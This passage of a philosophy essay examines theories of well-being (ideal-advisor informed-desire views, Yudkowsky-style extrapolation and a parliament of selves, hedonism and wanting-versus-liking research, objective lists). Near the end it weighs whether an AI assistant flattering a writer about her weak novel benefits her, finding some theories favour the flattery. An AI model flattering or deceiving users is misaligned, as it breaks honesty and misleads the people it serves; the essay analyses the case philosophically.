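To advise the writer well, her fully informed self would need to know what it is like to learn that the novel is weak and what it is like never to find out. She could hardly learn this by living through both, because someone who has learned the truth can't go back to happy ignorance. In the mid-1990s several philosophers argued that such difficulties defeat the advisor version of informed-desire theory and any other version that requires full information. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach "unworkable", but fifteen years later he still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being.

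### Lives that nobody could compare

Sobel's main argument has two premises. The first is that a person can judge some lives only by experiencing them, because no description conveys what they are like. The second is that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another as she otherwise would have. Sobel gives the example of an advisor comparing all the first kisses someone might have had. The advisor would need to know what each is like for a person who has never kissed anyone, but after a few of them she can no longer experience a kiss that way.

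The case of the orphan who grew up in a monastery raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose his advisor tries working as a cook and then tries the monastery. In the monastery, the advisor will miss the kitchen or be relieved to have left it, and the orphan would do neither. The advisor can avoid this by starting with the monastery, but if he then tries cooking before gardening, he comes to gardening as a former cook, which the orphan would never have been.

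Sobel thinks amnesia is the best way around this problem. The advisor lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But she then has to compare the lives from the standpoint of someone who suddenly remembers a great many of them, a standpoint she didn't have while living any of them. Remembering life in the monastery this way may be very unlike having lived it. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane. One could stipulate that it doesn't, but perhaps it would drive anyone insane who was similar enough to the actual person to speak for her.

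Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering character. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing between licorice and peach ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't give anyone new tastes, but living either of those lives means cultivating or stifling some sensibilities. To appreciate both lives, the advisor would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

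The worry about insanity seems the weakest part of the objection. If we can already imagine an advisor who holds thousands of lives in mind, we can also imagine that she stays sane. But this makes her less like the person she advises. Sobel wrote that the limits that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Murphy compares this problem with a familiar complaint about John Rawls's theory of justice, that the people who choose principles in his imagined original position are too detached from the settings in which real people make decisions.

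A better reply is to deny that judging a life requires having lived it. A woman who has watched her sister's first year as a widow knows a good deal about what it would be like to lose her own husband. An advisor with perfect powers of imagination might know the rest, without becoming a widow or forgetting that she isn't one. Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't prove that a suitable advisor is impossible, and can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, thinks the argument does succeed against the usual form of the theory. Much depends on how closely one has to compare the lives. It takes little imagination to see that prison would be worse for the orphan than the monastery, but whether gardening would suit him slightly better than cooking may depend on details that only living both lives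 would reveal.

### Advice that changes

Even if the advisor could take everything in, her advice might depend on when she is asked. A person's outlook changes over her life, and the fully informed versions of her at twenty and at sixty may want different things for her. Her outlook may also change as she samples different lives. Choosing one of these advisors looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires some way of weighing it. A defender of the theory could reply that the advisors would all agree once they knew everything, but would need to argue for this.

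In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers a person who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. He suggests judging each life by how she would feel about it while leading it. Suppose that as a wife she would favour married life with a strength of 3 and single life with a strength of 5, and that as a single woman she would favour single life with a strength of 2 and married life with a strength of 6. On his view, marrying is better for her because she would favour her own life more as a wife (3) than as a single woman (2), even though she will wish she hadn't married.

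This gives a definite answer if the numbers from the two lives are on the same scale. Rosati cites Allan Gibbard's defence of an old view, which Gibbard traces to Sidgwick among others, that comparing two possible versions of one person is as problematic as comparing two people. Bykvist's suggestion also leaves the advisor with little to do. Like the simple theory, it depends on the attitudes each life would contain, so predicting those attitudes is enough to apply it.

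Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, grants that these theories have an "undeniable" appeal because they link a person's good to what motivates her, but he objects that her informed desires depend on how she receives the information. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have children. She first hears at length about broken nights and money worries, and later about the pleasure other people take in their grown-up children. She might end up with a settled wish to have none, whereas hearing the same facts in the opposite order might have left her wanting three.

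Brandt wanted people to bring the relevant information to mind vividly and repeatedly, but vividness can mislead. Someone who watches films of plane crashes for a week may never want to fly again, although she has learned nothing false. A defender of the theory can count only the desires a person would form regardless of the order and manner in which the information was presented. This gives the defender a principled answer to Loeb, but no answer for the woman who is wondering about children. Perhaps neither life is better for her. One of two lives need not be better than the other, just as there need not be an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

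### Better off dead

Sobel's remaining objection is that an advisor accustomed to perfection might think her actual self would be better off dead. Similarly, someone who imagines living with severe brain damage may compare that life with her current one and judge it not worth living because she would have lost so much. The advisor might make the same mistake about an ordinary life that is worth living.

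Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 raise this objection against extrapolated volition in a LessWrong post. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the advisor's mistake comes from the known human tendency to evaluate outcomes as gains and losses relative to one's current position. People typically feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. Experimenters can exploit this to give people circular preferences, so any method of working out what a person wants already has to convert gains and losses into a consistent ranking of outcomes. Once the method has done so, and has an accurate model of how the actual person experiences her life, the advisor no longer sees an ordinary life as a catastrophe.

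Loss aversion can't make the advisor wrongly prefer death to the actual person's life unless she also treats death differently from everything else. Suppose the advisor's own life is worth 100, the actual person's life 10 and death 0, and that she counts losses double. Compared with her own life, the actual life is a loss of 90, which counts as −180, and death is a loss of 100, which counts as −200, so she still prefers the life. She makes the mistake only if she measures the actual life against her own but death against zero, which an ideally rational advisor presumably wouldn't do. The objection is therefore less serious than the others, unless the advisor finds ordinary life contemptible for reasons unrelated to gains and losses.

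### Whether the advisor speaks for the person

Rosati also argues that even if an ideal advisor could exist, the person she advises might have no reason to listen. On Rosati's view, what is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about. But to understand everything, the advisor may need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks, and may therefore care about different things. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her advisor has to empathise with them, and so wants her to be more tactful. If the woman has no empathy, she may care about her advisor's wishes no more than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order.

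Shemmer mentions a similar worry about an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. The mathematician's desire to tackle another theorem has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. Railton's version avoids the simplest form of this problem, because the mathematician need not want the labourer to do any mathematics, but Railton still has to explain how the mathematician decides what to want for the labourer. Shemmer compares them to John and his neighbour. John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, and obviously wants this for his own sake. Similarly, if the mathematician enjoys leisure himself but wants the labourer to work hard, we should not conclude that hard work is good for the labourer.

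A theory that defines well-being by the wishes of a benevolent advisor is circular, because a benevolent person is one who tries to promote someone else's well-being. Railton asks what the advisor would want if he were in the actual person's position. The ordinary concern people have for their own future does not ensure that he would want what is best for himself, since the father with the life insurance policy cared about other things more than his own future. If we tell the advisor to set such desires aside and consider only his own good, the theory is circular again.

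Rosati is not sure how much her objection proves. She allows that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want a bird's-eye view. If the labourer wants to know what he is missing, someone who has known both lives seems a good person to ask. Beaulieu adds in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. The tactless woman might wish she were kinder, which would give her a reason of her own to listen to a kinder self.

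Sarch (2010) rejects the premise that only something a person is capable of caring about can be good for her in itself. He examines five arguments that Rosati gives for it and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, Rosati's objection loses a premise it depends on, but this doesn't help a desire theorist much, because the main reason for basing well-being on desires is the thought that a person's good must engage her. Someone who gives up that thought might as well adopt an objective list.

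Rosati's arguments concern advisors who know everything about a person's options. Norlin suggests a more modest idealization, which asks what someone would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. In later work, according to Sobel, she counts the desires people would have under conditions they themselves accept as authoritative when sober and alert. Such advisors are much easier to recognise as oneself. However, Loeb points out that limiting the information to the science of a person's own day makes her good depend too much on when she lives. If nobody had yet discovered that the supplement damages the liver, a modest advisor might recommend it.

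### Why a subjectivist should correct desires at all

Rosati asks whether an advisor has authority over the actual person, whereas Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why a desire theorist should want an advisor at all. He poses a dilemma. A theory based on actual desires has an obvious rationale but gives hopeless answers about what is good for people. A theory based on informed desires gives better answers, but the natural reason for informing desires is to make them better at detecting what is good, as in his example of charging a watch's battery. A desire theorist can't appeal to that reason, because they believe that our desires make things good.

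A defender of the ideal advisor might say that giving the right answers is enough to justify the theory. Enoch replies that one could invent any number of theories that gave the right answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. The defender might instead point out that people who are unsure whether they would like a job or a town try to imagine it more fully, and trust their reactions more once they have. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is something to find out and that imagining things fully helps them find it. He concedes that his argument has much less force against someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel observes that Railton, Brandt and several other leading defenders of informed desires present their theories as revisions of this kind.

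Sobel himself answers that information gives a person a more accurate idea of the thing she wants, and he illustrates this with the ice-cream test. He grants that the woman who is wrong about her high-school sweetheart has a desire to marry him, but he reserves "really want" for desires that rest on an accurate idea of their object. He also doubts that anyone has adopted the theory to rig the results. It is nearly impossible to know what a fully informed person would want, so someone who had already decided on the answers would be unlikely to choose such a test.

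Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel seems to have shown that a subjectivist can have a reason to inform desires without presupposing an independent good. Dorsey goes further, holding that subjectivism requires some idealization, though not the kind most subjectivists use.

Sobel's reason doesn't justify every correction that theorists have wanted to make. Being calmer or less hateful may change what a person wants without giving her a better idea of what her options are like. The reason is also awkward for Sobel, who accepts that an idealization loses this support to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast, and who argued in 1994 that nobody could accurately forecast every life open to her. The reply to Enoch is therefore most convincing for ordinary choices among a few options, where a person can form a fairly accurate idea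 of each, and least convincing for an advisor who has to compare every life she might lead.

### Extrapolation and the parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and crazy88 ask whether Sobel's objections also affect an AI that tries to extrapolate one person's volition. They think the objections matter even though such an AI needs only a useful method, not a definition of well-being. The person's extrapolated volition will probably depend on the time the AI extrapolates it from. And if she has to experience lives to judge them, the AI would seem to need something like the amnesia procedure.

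Yudkowsky replied that an AI could reason from an abstract model of the possible lives without living them, so there would be nothing to forget. He also questioned whether having led a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was wonderful, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather have the AI judge possible futures by his present values, which include some concern for desires he may later have. He admitted that this mostly moves Sobel's problem elsewhere, because the AI still has to decide how much those later desires count. He also had no good idea how something without conscious experiences could have values about them.

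The heroin example is persuasive because almost nobody wants to become an addict. It does not generalise to the orphan, whose present values come from never having seen anything outside the monastery. Judging a life in the garden by those values may only reflect his ignorance.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose a parliament of possible selves, adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing along different paths. Some of these selves would form a parliament that voted on what to do for her, and they could trade votes. No self would have to live more than one life or forget anything, and the selves could negotiate their disagreements. Muehlhauser and crazy88 say they would feel better informed about their own values if they knew how their parliaments had voted.

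They also acknowledge several difficulties. No member has the experience to compare her life with all the others. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, choosing members at random would give most of the votes to insane people. Members who had become used to a much better life might still look down on the actual person. Sufficiently detailed simulations might also be people to whom we had obligations.

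The voting rules pose a further problem. Suppose the orphan's parliament contains a monk, a cook and a gardener, each of whom naturally prefers his own life:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monk | monastery | kitchen | garden |
| Cook | kitchen | garden | monastery |
| Gardener | garden | monastery | kitchen |

The parliament's members prefer, by two votes to one, the monastery to the kitchen, the kitchen to the garden, and the garden to the monastery. If they first vote between the kitchen and the garden, and then between the winner and the monastery, the monastery wins. If they start with the monastery and the kitchen, the garden wins. Letting members bargain according to how strongly they feel might break the cycle, but this again requires comparing the strength of feeling in different lives. The parliament may still give useful advice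 even though its result depends on the order of the votes. But if that result defined what is good for the orphan, his good would depend on the order too.

### Many idealizations and none privileged

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* raises a corresponding objection to the view that what is valuable relative to someone is whatever an idealized version of him would value. This view covers more than well-being, but the objection applies equally to an ideal advisor. Information and brainwashing can both change what people value, and a defender of the view needs to say which changes count as improvements without relying on an independent truth about value.

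It is hard to distinguish experiences that inform a person from those that corrupt her. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to her. After reading it, she would think it had opened her eyes, but she now thinks she should avoid it. If full information includes the experience of reading every book, her idealized self is an egoist. Excluding this novel apparently requires some prior view about which books corrupt people.

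Full information still seems to Carlsmith like the most promising way to pick out a privileged idealization, but he doubts that it can. A mind that held all that information would be vastly larger than ours, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing among tiny flowing mirrors, which compute something he can't explain to ordinary people. The being says that it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this enormous self has seen something precious or lost his way. He also doubts that more facts would settle conflicts among a person's basic values. If imperfect knowledge of the world can't tell us what to want for its own sake, it is unclear why perfect knowledge would.

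If each person decided how she should be idealized, people would choose different procedures, and some would choose one that kept them ignorant for good. The objection that they wouldn't choose it if they were better informed appeals to an idealized choice of idealization, so we would still have to say how that choice should be idealized. A person's approval of a procedure afterwards isn't enough to justify it either, because thorough brainwashing would also produce approval.

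Carlsmith allows that the different idealizations might converge, and that even if they don't, they may agree on a lot. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would devote its life to eating bricks. A commenter on his essay suggests idealizing in small steps, each producing a version of the person whom she trusts to take the next step better than she could. The commenter regards this as a useful heuristic for finding out what is good, not a definition of it, and Carlsmith agrees that it is useful. He sometimes imagines a ghost that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

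He concludes that idealized selves are only candidate advisors, and that a person must choose which of them to follow. He thinks that in choosing, she partly creates her values rather than discovering them. This is easier to accept about what someone should live for than about how well her life goes. If her choice of advisor settled what was good for her, she could turn a miserable life into a good one by choosing an advisor who approved of it.

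### Verdicts that are hard to know and verdicts that do not exist

Some of these objections show only that an advisor's verdict would be hard to know. Nobody can gather all the information, an AI's model of a person may be wrong, and a vastly more intelligent advisor may be unable to explain her reasons, but there could still be a fact about what the advisor would say. The same is true of Sobel's first kisses and Rosati's contrasting characters if a good enough imagination could replace experience. If it couldn't, no possible advisor could make those comparisons, and there would be no such fact.

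The objections about changing outlooks, the order of information and the choice of idealization more directly threaten the idea that there is an answer. Each possible advisor may have a definite view, but if they disagree and nothing makes one of them the right one, there is no single advisor's verdict, and better prediction wouldn't help. This affects only the questions on which they disagree. Any advisor who knew about the woman's liver and shared her strong desire for health would tell her not to take the supplement. But the man with the AI companion might prefer his friends if he first vividly imagined ten years with them, and prefer the companion if he first imagined ten years of quiet evenings. If so, the advisor version does not determine whether the companion has left him worse off.

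Rosati's doubt about authority and Enoch's question would remain even if there were a verdict. If the man's advisors all agreed, and he knew for certain what they wanted for him, he could still ask why their agreement should settle what is good for him. Sobel's worry about an advisor who thinks us better off dead raises the same question, because if her verdict defined what was good for a person, it could not be biased.

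## Hedonism and the gap between wanting and enjoying

Hedonists can explain how people are mistaken about their own good without appealing to an ideal advisor. They hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, so a person who gets everything she wants and enjoys none of it is not well off. A fully informed version of her might accurately predict what she would enjoy, but this advisor's wishes wouldn't make anything good for her.

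### Adding up pleasure and pain

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, measured the value of an experience mainly by its intensity and duration. Suppose a man has longed for years to go on a cruise. When he goes, he is bored and slightly seasick for ten days, each worth −1 to him. At home he would have pottered about in his garden, which he has never longed to do, and each day would have been worth 2. The cruise totals −10 and the garden 20, so by this measure he is worse off for getting his wish, however much he wanted the cruise.

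A hedonist, unlike a simple desire theorist, thinks that satisfying a desire has no value in itself. It benefits someone only if she enjoys the result or suffers less because of it. Desire usually comes before any enjoyment, and nothing guarantees that the two will match. Heathwood's version of the desire theory may give the same answer about the cruise, because the man probably stops wanting to be on the ship once he is aboard. The two theories would disagree about a passenger who still wanted to be there for its own sake but felt no pleasure. Philosophers dispute whether such a passenger is possible.

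By Bentham's sum, a long enough life of faint pleasure is better than a good human life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul in heaven choosing between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels very faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If the human life is worth 100 units a year and the oyster's 0.01, the oyster's total overtakes the human's after 800,000 years. Yet many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality, so that no amount of animal pleasure matches the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Critics reply that if neither intensity nor duration makes reading Shakespeare better, something other than its pleasantness must, and so Mill has given up hedonism. Theories that add up satisfied desires face the same problem, as Parfit's endless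 life of small pleasures shows, so the oyster is no reason to prefer them.

### "Wanting" without "liking"

The best-known evidence that people and animals pursue things without enjoying them comes from research on addiction. In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how they came to reject this. Berridge measured rats' pleasure by their facial expressions, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. He expected blocking dopamine to reduce the lip-licking, but it didn't. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank of their own accord, yet they reacted normally when experimenters put a sweet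 solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without any sign that they enjoyed it more.

Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards rewards and the cues that predict them, but not "liking", the pleasure of having them. In their theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people lastingly more reactive. The sight of a pipe or a familiar street then triggers increasingly strong "wanting", even if the drug gives the same pleasure as before or less. This would explain why people relapse months after their withdrawal symptoms have gone.

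Some evidence comes from people too. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, give sugar and milkshakes normal ratings for pleasantness even when they are apathetic about getting them. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low for them to feel, or another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

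The most striking results again come from rats. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used laser light to stimulate neurons in the amygdala whenever a rat came near a metal rod that gave painful shocks. The rats kept going back to the rod. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment to find out which neurons were responsible. Over the first three days, the affected rats took an average of about 14 shocks a session, against 1.75 for control rats. When the experimenters put a barrier in the way, these rats climbed over it and took ten to twelve shocks in twenty minutes, compared with only two or three when the laser was off.

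The rats do not seem to have put up with the shocks for the sake of the laser. Coming within two centimetres of the rod was enough to switch the laser on, but no rat took advantage of this by staying close without touching. A dummy rod that came with the laser but gave no shocks attracted them no more than it attracted the controls. The rats still flinched, so the shocks probably still hurt. Nguyen and Berridge caution that the rats may have "wanted" the rod and not the shocks themselves. Berridge took part in both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

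Edmund Rolls interprets the evidence differently. His theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), holds that a single specification of a goal explains both why an animal works for a reward and what it feels on getting it. He calls the split between "wanting" and "liking" merely apparent. Results from a human study, *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* (2024), were mixed. People with compulsive sexual behaviour wanted sexual material more than a comparison group did, but did not like it more. However, more explicit material increased wanting equally in both groups, though the researchers had predicted a larger increase in the compulsive group.

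According to a rival account of addiction, people take drugs mainly to escape the distress of withdrawal. If that were the only reason, a hedonist would have to count each dose as good for the addict in the short run, because it relieves pain. Robinson and Berridge accept that many addicts take drugs for this reason, but point out that people also relapse when they feel no distress.

How strongly this evidence supports hedonism over desire theories depends on what "wanting" means. Robinson and Berridge put the word in quotation marks because they don't mean wanting in the ordinary sense, as they explain in a passage quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*. A person can "want" something without having a conscious goal. The cocaine users didn't even believe they were choosing cocaine. Their behaviour is strong evidence against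 the view of economists who define welfare by choice, but Heathwood can set it aside, because he counts only what genuinely attracts a person, and a dose she can't detect presumably doesn't. The harder case for him is an addict who consciously craves a drug, knows he is taking it, and gets no pleasure from it.

### Mispredicted enjoyment

People who aren't addicted to anything can also be disappointed by what they get. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson popularised a word for this in *Miswanting*, a chapter first published in 2000. According to World Wide Words, to miswant something is to believe mistakenly that getting it will make you happy.

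Gilbert, Wilson and their colleagues asked people to predict how they would feel after a break-up, a tenure decision or a football match, and compared the predictions with how people actually felt. People tended to expect stronger and longer-lasting feelings than they had, an error called the impact bias. One cause is that people concentrate on the event and forget how much else will be on their minds. College football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, but they did so less if they thought beforehand about what else would be on their minds after the game.

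Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that the usual method exaggerates the bias. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel in general. Later they ask them how they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people misunderstood the first question and predicted how they would feel about the event. Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, they asked students how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Some students predicted their happiness in general, and others predicted their happiness about the result. The researchers asked both kinds of question again after the election. They analysed answers from 394 students with a clear favourite, and also ran a study of exam grades and a meta-analysis. People predicted their feelings about events accurately, and overestimated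 only when both questions were about their feelings in general. Most had misread the question, and a clearer wording reduced the error.

Later findings are mixed. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* (2023) exposed people to events in virtual reality and found that they felt less strongly during the events than they had predicted, which is hard to attribute to a misread question. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) notes that, across different studies, people have overestimated, underestimated and accurately predicted their feelings.

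Even if the bias is real, people may still choose well. Someone who expects 8 units of pleasure from a car and 6 from a holiday, but would get 4 from the car and 3 from the holiday, is right to prefer the car. She is worse off for getting what she wanted only if she misjudges some options more than others and so picks the wrong one, or if she overpays. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of buyers who overestimate the pleasure of a new car and would have done better to spend the money on something else.

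Levine's distinction is useful to a hedonist even if it makes people look like better forecasters. Suppose a car gives its owner pleasure of intensity 6 whenever he thinks about it. Even if he predicts that intensity perfectly, he may badly overestimate the total pleasure if he thinks about the car for two hours a day in the first week but only two minutes a day a year later. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023) reports that people forecast the intensity of their feelings more accurately than how often they will have them or how long they will last. People also said they relied most on intensity when making big decisions, and medical students who predicted intensity well were more satisfied with their hospital training programmes some months later. Bentham's sum requires both intensity and duration, and people seem to be better at predicting intensity.

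### Lives that feel the same

If only pleasure and pain matter, nothing can make a person better or worse off without affecting what she experiences. James Griffin says that if someone cheats him out of an inheritance he never expected, he is worse off even if he never finds out. A hedonist can agree, because the money would have bought him pleasures. But if he would have left it in the bank and never thought about it, the hedonist has to say that he is no worse off.

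In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that could give someone any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. She would not know that she was in the machine, and it would never break down. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things and to be a certain kind of person, and the machine "limits us to a man-made reality". Many desire theorists agree. A woman who wants to write a great novel wants more than the experience of writing one, so in the machine her desire goes unsatisfied however happy she is.

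People may be reluctant to plug into the experience machine for other reasons. They may doubt that it would work, or may not want to abandon their families, which would be a reason to stay out even if plugging in were best for them. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the case and asked people to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along. If they cared above all about reality, nearly everyone should have wanted to leave, but many chose to stay. De Brigard suggested that people tend to prefer the life they are used to, and that this explains part of the reluctance to plug in. His result weakens any argument that relies on what people would choose. But it doesn't show that people think reality has no value, since someone might stay because she loves the people she believes she knows there.

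Eden Lin (2016) avoids these difficulties by not asking anyone to choose. He compares two lives that feel exactly alike, one real and one in the machine, and asks whether they are equally good for the people who live them. Hedonism implies that they are. Lin thinks the real life seems better, and that this gives us some, though not decisive, reason to reject hedonism.

Crisp suggests in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that hedonists should admit the force of this intuition and explain where it comes from. People who believe that friendship or writing is worthwhile apart from the pleasure it gives probably get more pleasure from it, because they can lose themselves in it. So even if hedonism were true, it would be good for us to have beliefs that conflict with it. This shows that the intuition could be useful even if it were false, but Crisp's explanation alone gives no reason to think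 that it is false. He claims only that philosophers dismiss hedonism too quickly.

Hedonists have two other replies. One is that really writing a novel is a different experience from seeming to write one, even if nobody could tell them apart from the inside. Crisp doubts that this helps, because if facts outside a person's awareness can change what her experience is, they might as well directly change how good her life is. The other reply, which Heathwood gives in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), is that a deceived life can be high in welfare and low in dignity or achievement. For readers who disagree, he describes a form of hedonism on which pleasure is worth more when what a person is pleased about is true. On this view, life in the machine is worse than the real life it resembles, but well-being no longer depends only on a person's mind.

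### What pleasure is

Bentham tended to think of pleasure as a sensation. The usual objection is that eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo have no feeling in common. Crisp replies on the hedonist's behalf that red and blue don't look alike either, but both are colours. Heathwood has a further objection. Suppose a woman wants peace and quiet and has no interest in pleasant sensations. She gets what she wants and is perfectly satisfied, yet if pleasure is a sensation, hedonism implies that she isn't very well off.

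Many hedonists therefore treat pleasure as the attitude of being pleased about something. The woman is pleased that it is quiet, so her life may be full of pleasure. A sensation is pleasant if the person having it is pleased to have it, which also explains how masochists can enjoy sensations that would hurt most people.

Heathwood goes further and explains this attitude in terms of desire. On his account, a person is pleased that something is so if and only if she simultaneously wants it to be so for its own sake and believes that it is so. The belief needn't be true. Al Gore, for example, was delighted for a while on election night in 2000 because he thought he had won.

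Heathwood tests this account against his own experience. He once craved Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, and hated the first mouthful. He no longer wanted the taste once it was in his mouth, so this isn't a case of getting what one wants without enjoying it. When his wife unexpectedly massaged his shoulders, he enjoyed it although he hadn't wanted it beforehand. But he wanted the sensations as soon as he noticed them, and would have said so if she had offered to stop. He also wants to floss his teeth the whole time he is doing it and gets no pleasure from it, but he wants to floss only for the sake of his teeth.

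His main argument for explaining pleasure by desire, rather than desire by pleasure, is that nobody can be pleased about something without believing it. He thinks two separate attitudes could not be tied together like this, so being pleased must consist partly of believing. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the other part is a desire, since it might be a feeling.

If Heathwood is right about pleasure, no passenger could want to be on the ship for its own sake, know that he is there, and not enjoy it, so hedonists and desire theorists can no longer disagree about such a passenger. Heathwood concludes that the best form of hedonism and the best form of the desire theory are the same theory, on which a person is well off to the extent that she believes she is getting what she wants. People can still long for things they won't enjoy, as Heathwood did with the cereal, but on this account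 they stop wanting them when they don't enjoy them, and both theories count the result as a disappointment. If pleasure is instead a felt quality, the joyless passenger is possible, and so is an addict who consciously craves his drug while he takes it and feels nothing. A desire theorist who counts such cravings would have to say, unlike a hedonist, that the drug is good in itself for the addict.

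Heathwood points out that hedonism and the desire theory could both take into account whether the person's belief is true and still be one theory. But most desire theorists require that the person actually get what she wants, and hedonists usually don't. Unless one side changes its view on this, they will keep disagreeing about the experience machine, whatever pleasure turns out to be.

A desire-based account of pleasure may also explain the paradox of hedonism, the observation that people who care only about their own pleasure tend to miss it. Mill wrote, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so." Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, traces the explanation to the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. If pleasure comes from satisfying desires, someone who wants only pleasure has no other desires to satisfy. Pleasure could still be what makes a life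 go well, because a thing can be good without being a good thing to aim at. Dietz thinks the paradox becomes an objection to hedonism if one also expects a theory of value to be safe for rational people to believe, but he argues that simple desire theories then face the same problem, and that more sophisticated versions of both theories can escape it.

### What the theory implies for the three requests

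According to hedonism, the supplement was bad for the woman who ordered it if she feels the damage. Suppose the extra energy adds 1 unit of pleasure a day for 150 days, and liver disease then takes away 3 a day for a year. The total is 150 − 1,095 = −945. But if the damage were painless, never shortened her life and never stopped her from doing anything she enjoyed, a hedonist would have to say the supplement did her good. On the simple desire theory, it would still be bad for her, because she wants to be healthy more than energetic.

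A hedonist finds no harm in the case of the man with the AI companion, because he enjoys his evenings about as much as he would have enjoyed evenings with his friends. If he kept opening the app without enjoying it, the hedonist would judge him worse off than he would have been with his friends. The case doesn't show how much real users enjoy such companions, which is a question for empirical studies.

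The writer is delighted with the praise and never learns that her novel is weak. On a hedonist view, the flattery was therefore better for her than honesty, unless honesty would have brought her more pleasure later. Her wish not to be deceived makes no difference on this view. The crude desire theory favoured honesty when her desire for praise had a strength of 6 and her desire not to be deceived a strength of 9. Heathwood's 2006 theory counts whether she believes her desires are satisfied. If the assistant flatters her, she believes that both are, and her total is 6 + 9 = 15. If it is honest, she believes that only her desire not to be deceived is satisfied, and her total is 9 − 6 = 3.

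Flattery can still be better for her even if we give weight to truth. If satisfactions that rest on a false belief count for nothing, she loses the 9, but she did get praise, so flattery is still better by 6 to 3. Honesty is better only if her delight is in the thought that the novel is good, not in the praise itself, because then the 6 also rests on a false belief and flattery is worth nothing to her. A hedonist who gives truth no extra weight can recommend honesty for her sake only by predicting its effects, for example that she would have rewritten the book and enjoyed the better one more than she enjoyed the praise.

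## Objective lists and theories that combine list and desire

Many people would say the flattered writer is missing something, however delighted she is, because knowing the truth about her own book is good for her. Hedonists can't say this, and desire theorists can say it only if she wants to know the truth. Objective-list theorists can say it whether or not she wants to know it, provided that knowledge is on their list. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, considers the objective-list theory more plausible at first sight than its main rivals. He borrows the observation that people asked what they want for those they love usually name several things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, and don't suppose that these are all really one thing. This observation favors list theories less than he suggests, because parents who want these things for a child generally expect her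 to want and enjoy them too.

### Which things are good and what makes them good

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, distinguishes enumerative theories, which state which things are good for people, from explanatory theories, which state what makes them good. The difference is like that between the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, and divine-command theory, which explains why acts are wrong. A list that includes friendship doesn't explain why friendship is good for anyone. The desire theory does explain this (friendship is good for a person because she wants it), but one has to look at each person's desires to find out what is good for that person.

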